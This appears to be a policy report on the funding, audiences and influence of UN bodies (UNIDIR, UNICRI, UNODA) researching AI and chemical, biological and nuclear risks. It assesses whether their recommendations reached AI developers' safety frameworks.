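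UNIDIR projects a deficit of $4.2 million for 2027, with revenue of $10.2 million and spending of $14.4 million. It could cover this from its balance, which would fall to $6.4 million. A second deficit of the same size would leave about $2.2 million, roughly the minimum UNIDIR wants to keep in reserve.

The projection is probably too pessimistic, because UNIDIR based it on a conservative scenario. In June 2026, the trustees heard that UNIDIR had received $13.2 million from 36 donors and was close to completing several multi-year agreements, according to the United Nations report on their 2026 meetings. They endorsed a baseline budget of $15 million for 2027 and a more ambitious one of $18.5 million. The $4.2 million is therefore better understood as money UNIDIR still has to raise than as a forecast of cuts.

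### How earmarking steers the topics

Donors can earmark a contribution, which restricts what the recipient may spend it on. In 2025, 44 per cent of UNIDIR's donor revenue was tightly earmarked and 49 per cent was softly earmarked for a research programme. Only 7 per cent, about $910,000, was unearmarked. Donors were slightly more restrictive in 2024, when 59 per cent was tightly earmarked and 5 per cent was unearmarked.

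Donors can keep a topic off the agenda just by not offering to fund it. Suppose UNIDIR's researchers wanted to study AI-designed toxins, which raise questions under both the BWC and the CWC. The director could propose the study and the trustees could approve it, but someone would still have to pay the researchers. Without a willing donor, UNIDIR could use some of its unrestricted money, which it also needs for its reserve, or fit the study into a grant for something broader. Otherwise the study would wait while one that a government had offered to pay for went ahead.

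For 2026, UNIDIR's trustees approved a conservative budget of $12.6 million and an "aspirational" one of $16.9 million. The additional $4.3 million was for work that the trustees considered worthwhile but that UNIDIR could do only if donors offered the money.

Staffing also gives some idea of where UNIDIR's money goes. In 2025, its security and technology programme had 20.5 full-time posts and its programme on weapons of mass destruction had 10. The comparison is rough because the technology programme also covers cybersecurity, but the difference may help explain why UNIDIR has published so much on military AI and so little on AI and chemistry.

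Donors can also take money back. UNIDIR had to return almost $1.4 million meant for its database of national laws on biological weapons. The trustees heard that this was the initiative worst affected by the fall in revenue. It appears to be the database that Mazeaud and Kastelic searched for cyberbiosecurity measures. If UNIDIR can't keep it up to date, nobody will be able to repeat the search to see whether governments have improved.

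Earmarking also has advantages. The EU's grant for the Science and Technology Watchtower commits UNIDIR to a set number of papers and briefings, so the EU can check what it received. Without that grant, UNIDIR might have done much less on AI and biology, because the UN's regular budget has never paid for research on this scale.

### Money for UNICRI and UNODA

UNICRI's *Partners Donors* says that the institute receives nothing from the UN's regular budget and that its resources are "always insufficient" to meet demand. The page gives no total, so UNICRI's budget is harder to assess than UNIDIR's.

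Italy, which hosts UNICRI, is an important donor. *2025 Voluntary contribution to UNICRI*, a record from the Italian aid agency AICS, shows €2.5 million in core support, which UNICRI can spend on its general work. AICS lists the same amount for 2026. According to AICS, Italy gave €1.5 million in 2024, but for a project on links between organised crime and terrorism in Africa.

Saudi Arabia and Japan paid for UNICRI's two 2021 studies of AI and terrorism, and the EU and Canada have supported its CBRN work. None of these donors needs to ask for a study that combines the two subjects. With core funding, which isn't tied to a particular project, UNICRI could start one itself.

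The EU paid about €1.8 million for UNODA's project with SIPRI. It has also funded UNIDIR's early-warning work and the network through which UNICRI does much of its CBRN training. These are small sums for the EU, but a change in its priorities would affect all three bodies at once.

### Diplomats, officials and students

Diplomats in Geneva and New York are UNIDIR's main audience. In 2025, UNIDIR taught 47 Geneva-based diplomats from 44 states and delegations in its yearly orientation course with UNODA. It also briefed all the UN's regional groups every quarter and held a two-day seminar for 40 diplomats in Sri Lanka. Its AI fellowship for women diplomats attracted more than 250 applications from 90 states.

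This teaching is especially useful to small countries, where one diplomat may cover nuclear weapons, biological weapons and AI. But diplomats usually change posts every few years, so UNIDIR has to keep teaching new ones. Diplomats also rarely regulate AI companies. A diplomat who learned at a UNIDIR briefing that biodesign tools were a growing risk would still have to persuade an economics or science ministry at home to act.

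UNICRI's work is mostly for police, prosecutors and other officials, but the institute also teaches students. UNICRI (2025) told ECOSOC that its master's course in transnational crime and justice completed its 18th edition in 2025, and that a newer one on cybercrime, cybersecurity and international law completed its second. UNODA reached AI students and their lecturers through its workshops with SIPRI.

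### What downloads and attendance show

UNIDIR publishes more figures about its audience than UNODA or UNICRI does. In 2025, it released 132 publications, 21 of them translations, and held 175 events with 21,000 participants. People in 193 countries downloaded its research.

The last figure shows that UNIDIR's work is available almost everywhere, but even a single download adds a country to the list. The figure doesn't show whether a minister's adviser or a student downloaded a paper, or whether anyone read it. The totals also cover everything UNIDIR does, including small arms and space, so they don't measure interest in AI and CBRN weapons specifically.

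Attendance more than doubled in 2025, mostly because of a few large events. The first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics had more than 500 participants in Geneva and another 6,000 online, or almost a third of the year's total. Someone who watched ten minutes online may count the same as someone who stayed for both days, and a diplomat who attended five events may count five times.

UNIDIR's online guides to national policies on AI and cybersecurity received more than 60,000 views from more than 55,000 users. If the actual totals are close to those figures, at least nine in ten users looked only once. Some probably found what they needed straight away, but few can have used the guides regularly.

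A short survey would be more informative. Six months after a briefing on AI and the BWC, UNIDIR could ask each delegation whether it had used the material in a statement, a proposal or advice to its capital, and publish how many said yes.

### Firmer signs of use

When governments use research, they often cite it or include a phrase from it in an agreed text. UNIDIR can point to several examples of its influence in other fields. The Secretary-General's 2025 report on small arms acknowledged UNIDIR's data on arms flows, and his report on women, peace and security cited UNIDIR's surveys of people leaving armed groups. UNIDIR's research on small armed uncrewed boats led to a proposal to change what states report to the UN's register of conventional arms. UNIDIR can evidently influence official documents when it has new data or a specific proposal for an existing process.

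The best example concerning biological weapons is an older one, UNIDIR's 2021 study of scientific advice, which was one of two sources for the "hybrid" body that BWC members have been negotiating. Few think tanks' ideas get that far into treaty talks. But the study was about how to organise scientific advice in general, and the body was still only a proposal after the Working Group's August 2026 session.

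UNIDIR's work on AI has also reached senior officials. In 2025, it briefed members of the Security Council on safe and trustworthy AI at an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that takes no decisions. In 2026, Puscas briefed the Secretary-General's Advisory Board on confidence-building measures for AI. The board then suggested that these measures could include sharing information, setting common testing standards, and helping states with less technical skill. It also called for urgent attention to the ways new technology affects nuclear and other weapons.

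This is a fairly clear path from a UNIDIR study to a report for the General Assembly. But the board's members are also UNIDIR's trustees, so they are likely to listen to its researchers. A government citing the study in its own proposal would be stronger evidence of demand.

The same caution applies to a working paper that UNIDIR submitted with 24 states during preparations for the 2026 NPT conference. UNIDIR helped to write it, so it isn't an independent citation, and it was about women, peace and security, not AI. In the Secretary-General's 2025 science report, UNODA cited UNIDIR on military AI but not on biology or chemistry.

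UNIDIR doesn't mention the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments, among its 2025 results. It may not track citations of its work there, but they would be worth counting because the review reaches AI officials who may never attend a disarmament meeting.

In June 2023, ECOSOC passed a resolution that praised UNICRI's role and encouraged its use of data and evidence. UNICRI says the resolution was the first of its kind since the institute opened in 1968. Italy's mission to the UN helped arrange the text. The resolution shows that UNICRI has political support, but not that any police force has changed its practice because of a study on AI.

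### Budget cuts

The UN is short of money partly because governments pay their compulsory contributions late. The United Nations' *UN80 Initiative Progress Report* (2026) puts these arrears at $6.6 billion in April 2026, almost double the 2022 figure. The UN cut posts by 21 per cent for 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026).

UNIDIR receives a yearly grant from the UN's regular budget. In 2025 the grant was about $786,000 and mainly paid the salaries of UNIDIR's director and executive officer. The revised UN budget for 2026 cuts the grant by 20 per cent, to about $629,000, which is less than the two salaries cost in 2025 (about $719,000). UNIDIR has argued that it should be exempt from the cut.

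A larger grant would have given UNIDIR more freedom. Before the crisis, a UNODA review found that the regular budget should cover five more senior posts, including three heads of research programmes. This would have cost another $1.3 million, and the trustees agreed that 2026 was a bad time to ask for it. The people who plan UNIDIR's research therefore still depend largely on donors for their pay.

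In 2025, UNIDIR stopped creating positions, limited travel to essential trips and left the deputy director's job vacant. It has also moved some staff to cheaper cities. Most of its researchers have contracts in US dollars, and the weak dollar had reduced their real pay in Geneva. After contributions recovered in 2026, UNIDIR gave these researchers a 5 per cent raise. By the middle of the year its staff had grown to 81, while much of the UN was shrinking.

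### The UN80 reform

In May 2025, PassBlue (2025), a news site that covers the UN, published a UN memo that suggested merging UNIDIR with UNITAR, the training institute where UNIDIR began. The memo also proposed closer coordination with the OPCW, which might have helped UNIDIR fill its gap on AI and chemical weapons. By September, the Secretary-General had instead proposed bringing UNIDIR into UNODA.

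UNODA and UNIDIR set up a joint task force in January 2026, and the trustees endorsed its recommendations in June. The two bodies would plan research together, share some support services and coordinate their publicity. They would run pilot projects in 2026 and 2027 and move to "a more integrated model" from 2028. UNIDIR would keep its statute.

Joint planning by UNODA and UNIDIR could help research on AI and CBRN risk. UNODA has contacts among AI students and lecturers, UNIDIR has a network of biological and chemical weapons experts, and neither has done much to bring the two groups together. But UNODA needs every government's trust, so it might steer joint plans away from subjects that would annoy one of them. A promise of research independence protects what UNIDIR's researchers write about a subject, but it protects them less well if officials outside UNIDIR help choose the subject.

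UNICRI may face a bigger change. The *UN80 Initiative Action Plan* (2025) puts the heads of the UN's drugs and crime office and its counter-terrorism office jointly in charge of work that includes UNICRI's integration. The merger could help UNICRI's AI research, because the counter-terrorism office includes UNCCT, UNICRI's co-author on both 2021 studies. It would save little from the UN's regular budget, which doesn't fund UNICRI.

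Governments are sometimes willing to approve such mergers. UN News' *General Assembly backs creation of new UN learning institute under UN80 reforms* (2026) reports that the Assembly agreed to combine UNITAR with the UN's staff college. UNIDIR has more time, because its closer integration with UNODA is not due to begin until 2028. The EU's grant for the Watchtower runs out at around the same time, so UNIDIR may have to settle its relationship with UNODA and find new money for its work on AI and biology in the same year.

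## Whether the research reaches AI developers

Many recommendations in the UN studies require action by AI developers, but these companies are not the studies' main readers. UN researchers might meet a company's staff, who might then cite the research, and the company might change its practices because of it. There is solid evidence that meetings took place, but little sign that they changed how any company works.

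### Meetings with developers

On 18 October 2024, UNODA, SIPRI and the EU held a panel on civilian AI alongside the General Assembly's disarmament committee. UNODA counted more than 60 participants. One of the four panellists was Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI companies. He drew lessons from earlier technologies and assured the audience that companies were prepared to act responsibly.

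Meserole was a good choice because he could pass on a concern about biological weapons to six large developers at once. The forum consults Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to identify thresholds of unacceptable risk, especially in biology and cybersecurity, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM. UNODA's account of the panel covers principles and cooperation with governments but doesn't mention any discussion of how companies test for biological risk.

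No AI company was on stage for UNODA's session at the AI for Good summit in July 2025. The audience of more than 200 may have included developers' staff, but UNODA doesn't say who was there. The summit can attract the industry's leaders. Keaten and Chan reported in *OpenAI’s Altman sidesteps questions about governance, Johansson at UN AI summit* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke there by video in May 2024 and faced awkward questions about governance. But the International Telecommunication Union runs the summit, and Altman's appearance was not part of UNODA's project.

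UNODA and SIPRI had more contact with developers in private. They held closed roundtables with companies, and Boulanin and colleagues name five large developers among those they consulted. They also consulted Boston Dynamics, which discussed misuse in an April 2024 episode of the project's podcast. The company had developed its own methods to detect when someone had armed one of its robot dogs or taken it near gunfire.

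UNIDIR relied heavily on Microsoft, its partner in the RAISE roundtable. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* (2025), the programme of the first conference, lists five speakers on a "Tech Leaders" panel. Michael Karimian of Microsoft was the only one from a large AI developer. The others came from Advai, Comand AI, Mozilla and a South African university. Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) describes a UNIDIR session in June 2025 where Karimian was the only panellist from a company.

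The table covers named speakers at UNIDIR's two conferences, its June 2025 session and its briefings on biological weapons, and at UNODA's two events.

| Developer | Speakers at these events | Named in UNODA and SIPRI's consultations? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | None | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | Yes |
| Google | Paree Zarolia, March 2025 | Yes (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | None | No |
| Microsoft | Michael Karimian, March 2025, June 2025 and June 2026 | Yes |
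| OpenAI | None | Yes |
| Chinese developers | None | No |

The table probably understates contact with AI developers. Boulanin and colleagues name the companies only as examples, and anyone could attend the 2025 conference without speaking. Some RAISE members also keep their names off the public list.

Even so, the lack of Chinese developers is a serious gap. The Chinese speakers at UNIDIR's 2026 conference were diplomats and academics, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, who joined a session on American and Chinese norms for AI. They could explain Chinese policy, but probably not what a Chinese company had found when it tested its own model.

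Karimian works on digital diplomacy at Microsoft, so he is used to working with governments but probably doesn't run tests for biological risk. A UN researcher who wanted to influence those tests would also need to meet the people who design them.

### Citations

The UN project has clearly used information from AI developers. Boulanin and colleagues cite the industry extensively, including the Frontier Model Forum's papers on red-teaming and on thresholds for biological risk, Anthropic's safety policy, and OpenAI's account of how people misused its early models.

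It is less clear whether developers cite the UN studies in return. A proper search would look for references to UNIDIR, UNODA, SIPRI and UNICRI in developers' safety frameworks, in the system cards where they report tests of new models, and in the forum's papers on biological risk. Without that search, it would be wrong to claim either that developers use the research or that they ignore it.

Boulanin and colleagues list 12 companies' frameworks, but the editions they list predate their own November 2025 report, so none could have cited it. The 15 April version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out more than three months before UNODA's handbook, so it couldn't have cited that either. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) would be a better test, because it took effect on 8 July 2026, which gave Anthropic more than seven months to consider the report.

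A lack of citations would be only weak evidence that the research had no effect, because safety frameworks are company rules and need few references. An employee could also pick up an idea at a closed roundtable and use it without leaving a public trace. Conversely, a company might list a UN study as background reading without following its advice.

Companies' own preferences better indicate where they look for information. At a closed meeting, several representatives of large companies told Boulanin and colleagues that the Frontier Model Forum was the most useful place for companies to share information. They thought national AI institutes could provide formal reporting channels and expertise on national security. Boulanin and colleagues don't report anyone suggesting a UN body for either purpose.

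### Which came first?

The table lists the main steps in UNODA and SIPRI's work beside what companies and governments did, because a recommendation can't have caused something a company was already doing.

| Date | UNODA and SIPRI | Companies and governments |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | SIPRI publishes a study of responsible AI research | – |
| 13–14 September 2023 | They hold their first expert dialogue | – |
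| 19 September 2023 | – | Anthropic publishes its first safety policy |
| December 2023 | – | OpenAI publishes its first safety framework |
| May 2024 | – | Leading developers promise at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks |
| Spring 2025 | They hold closed roundtables with the largest companies | – |
| July 2025 | UNODA publishes the handbook | The EU publishes its code of practice |
| November 2025 | SIPRI publishes the recommendations to industry | – |
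| February 2026 | – | Anthropic issues version 3.0 of its policy |
| April 2026 | – | Anthropic gives a trust the power to request outside reviews |
| December 2026 | – | Six companies are due to hire outside auditors |

Companies had thresholds for dangerous capabilities long before the recommendations. Anthropic published its first policy five days after the first UNODA and SIPRI dialogue ended, too soon for the dialogue to have inspired it. By October 2024, the policy required stronger safeguards for models that could help people develop CBRN weapons, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules.

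OpenAI dates its first Preparedness Framework to December 2023. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the two capability levels in the 2025 version. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while one with "Critical" capability could introduce unprecedented ways. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical risks, but puts nuclear and radiological risks in a separate group for which it is still developing tests.

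SIPRI's 2020 study came before both companies' frameworks, so it might have influenced them. But Boulanin and colleagues write that the AI community had widely recognised the case for preventing harm for more than a decade. The companies could have taken the idea from many other places.

Developers were already doing some outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had used outside specialists, and a November 2024 news report that Boulanin and colleagues cite describes Anthropic and the American government testing whether a model would reveal sensitive nuclear information.

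Boulanin and colleagues also recommended that companies improve the legal and technical conditions for independent testers, because companies' terms of service often discourage outsiders from attacking a released model or make it practically impossible. A researcher who gets around a chatbot's safeguards to show that they are weak may break the same rules as someone who wants to misuse it.

**Openness about methods.** Anthropic's 2026 changes are the most plausible case of UN influence, because they came after the report and resemble its advice. Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February, with new measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In April, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers.

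The July version of the policy has separate sections on how Anthropic selects the reviewers, what access they get, what their review should contain and what Anthropic may redact before publishing a report. Company representatives had told UNODA and SIPRI they were worried that too much detail could help an attacker, and redaction is one way to address that.

These changes have simpler explanations than the UN project. Anthropic said it had learned from more than two years of using the policy. Independent experts were also asking companies for more detail, and Boulanin and colleagues cite a proposed standard from September 2025 for reporting chemical and biological tests.

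In the most recent step, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary accord that the White House announced in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so some auditors may begin work before the standards exist.

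An auditor may also do a different job from the testers Boulanin and colleagues had in mind, since an auditor could find that a company had followed all of its own procedures without asking a model any questions about biology. In any case, the accord is unlikely to have resulted from UN research, because the same American administration had rejected international oversight of AI in 2025.

### Could the meetings still have had an effect?

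UNODA and SIPRI consulted companies for years before publishing their recommendations, so they could have influenced a company before the recommendations came out. One way to check is to compare companies that took part in the consultations with companies that apparently did not.

Boulanin and colleagues' list of the companies they consulted includes only five of the 12 that have published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta, Nvidia and xAI are among the seven not listed. Of the six companies in the American accord, the list includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX.

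The comparison is rough because the list is incomplete, and a company could have copied a competitor that attended. But it suggests that companies didn't need contact with the UN project to adopt these measures. The promises at the Seoul summit are a more convincing explanation for the frameworks.

OpenAI's treatment of political misuse also suggests that developers set their own priorities. Political misuse was the main concern of the experts UNODA and SIPRI polled, ahead of cyberattacks and physical attacks. In 2025, OpenAI removed the risk of AI persuading people on a large scale from the framework that sets its thresholds, though it still limits the use of its products for political campaigning and investigates influence operations.

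UN researchers and companies may agree simply because they talk to the same specialists and respond to the same events. Stronger evidence of influence would be an employee's statement that a roundtable had changed a draft policy, or an unusual proposal that appeared first in a UN paper and later in a company's rules. The November recommendations are too general to provide the second kind. Many people had already called for more transparency, so nobody could trace a company's decision to this report.

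UNODA could look for the first kind fairly easily, with an anonymous survey of everyone who attended the company roundtables.

### Why the research may not get through

One problem is that long studies usually arrive too late to affect a particular draft of a company's policy. Anthropic moved from version 3.0 of its policy to version 3.4 in less than five months, while UNODA and SIPRI spent about three years on their project before SIPRI published the main report. A long study can still explain lasting problems, such as competition between companies, but a two-page comment sent while a company was revising its policy would have a better chance of affecting the draft.

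Distance may also make it harder for the research to reach developers. UNIDIR held both of its conferences in Geneva, while several leading developers are based in or near San Francisco. Denmark has a tech ambassador in Silicon Valley, and one of the ambassador's advisers, Troels Boe, spoke at UNIDIR's 2025 conference. UN researchers might meet more of the people who test models by visiting the area regularly than by inviting companies to Switzerland.

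Language is a bigger obstacle for smaller organisations than for the American companies. Boulanin and colleagues found that the supporting material from civil society is mostly in English and rarely connects AI with international security, except on subjects such as CBRN weapons. They add that students and small firms often lack the vocabulary to see how their work might affect security.

UNIDIR found that scientists have to put their advice in terms diplomats can use. Disarmament experts have to do the same for engineers. Engineers could act much more easily on a request to run a named test before release, and to restrict the model if it scores above a certain level, than on a warning that AI may lower the barriers to biological weapons.

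The UN studies contain little technical detail of this kind. Boulanin and colleagues criticised the EU and G7 codes for not explaining how to evaluate a model, but their own advice to companies doesn't explain it either, partly because companies gave them only general information about their tests. The problem is circular because UN researchers can't write detailed advice without knowing how companies work, and companies that already know more than the researchers have little reason to read general advice.

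Confidentiality makes that problem harder to solve. Digital Watch reported that at UNIDIR's June 2025 session, Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that companies would open up their algorithms, because they want to protect their core technology. An American company might be even more reluctant to give a dangerous test result to an organisation that serves nearly every government, including rivals of the United States.

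The UN bodies would probably do better to offer companies knowledge that doesn't depend on company secrets, such as how the treaties define a weapon, how inspectors look for violations and why some past weapons programmes struggled. But this expertise is spread across several organisations, so a company with a question about a toxin would first have to work out whom to ask, and a single contact point would help.

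Some developers may not know that the UN wants to talk to them. At the October 2024 panel, Kerstin Vignard of Johns Hopkins University said that many researchers do not know that people working on governance want to cooperate with them.

### Students, small firms and states

UNODA, SIPRI and UNIDIR could fairly reply that the largest developers were never their main audience. Boulanin and colleagues wrote the November report mainly for people who work on AI governance, UNODA's handbook is for practitioners and teachers, and UNIDIR's biological weapons briefings are for diplomats.

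This is a good defence of the briefings, because a diplomat can use one to negotiate a better treaty even if nobody at OpenAI has heard of it. It works less well for the November report, because Boulanin and colleagues addressed five recommendations to industry, the first three mostly to major companies. UNIDIR has also set itself a higher standard for its work on military AI. Gosia Loy, the co-deputy head quoted by UN News, wanted the technology community to take part in the "design, development and use of the frameworks" that keep AI safe.

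The reply is strongest for students and small firms, because they have much less expertise to draw on than the large developers. Boulanin and colleagues found that understanding among the students and small firms they met was "superficial and uneven", so a UN handbook could help them more.

Doctoral students who attended the workshops may also have taken what they learned into jobs at the large companies. If several joined safety teams there, the workshops might have reached those companies more effectively than the conferences did.

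The research could also reach developers indirectly through governments, which, unlike UN bodies, can impose requirements on them. The EU is the most promising case because it funded the UNODA project and its AI Office supervises general-purpose models. If the office asked for a particular test for biological risk because of a UN study, large developers would have to respond even if none of their staff had read the study.

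The office already has some contact with the UN's work on biological weapons through Friederike Grosse-Holz, who spoke at UNIDIR's February 2026 briefing, though she was there to advise the diplomats.
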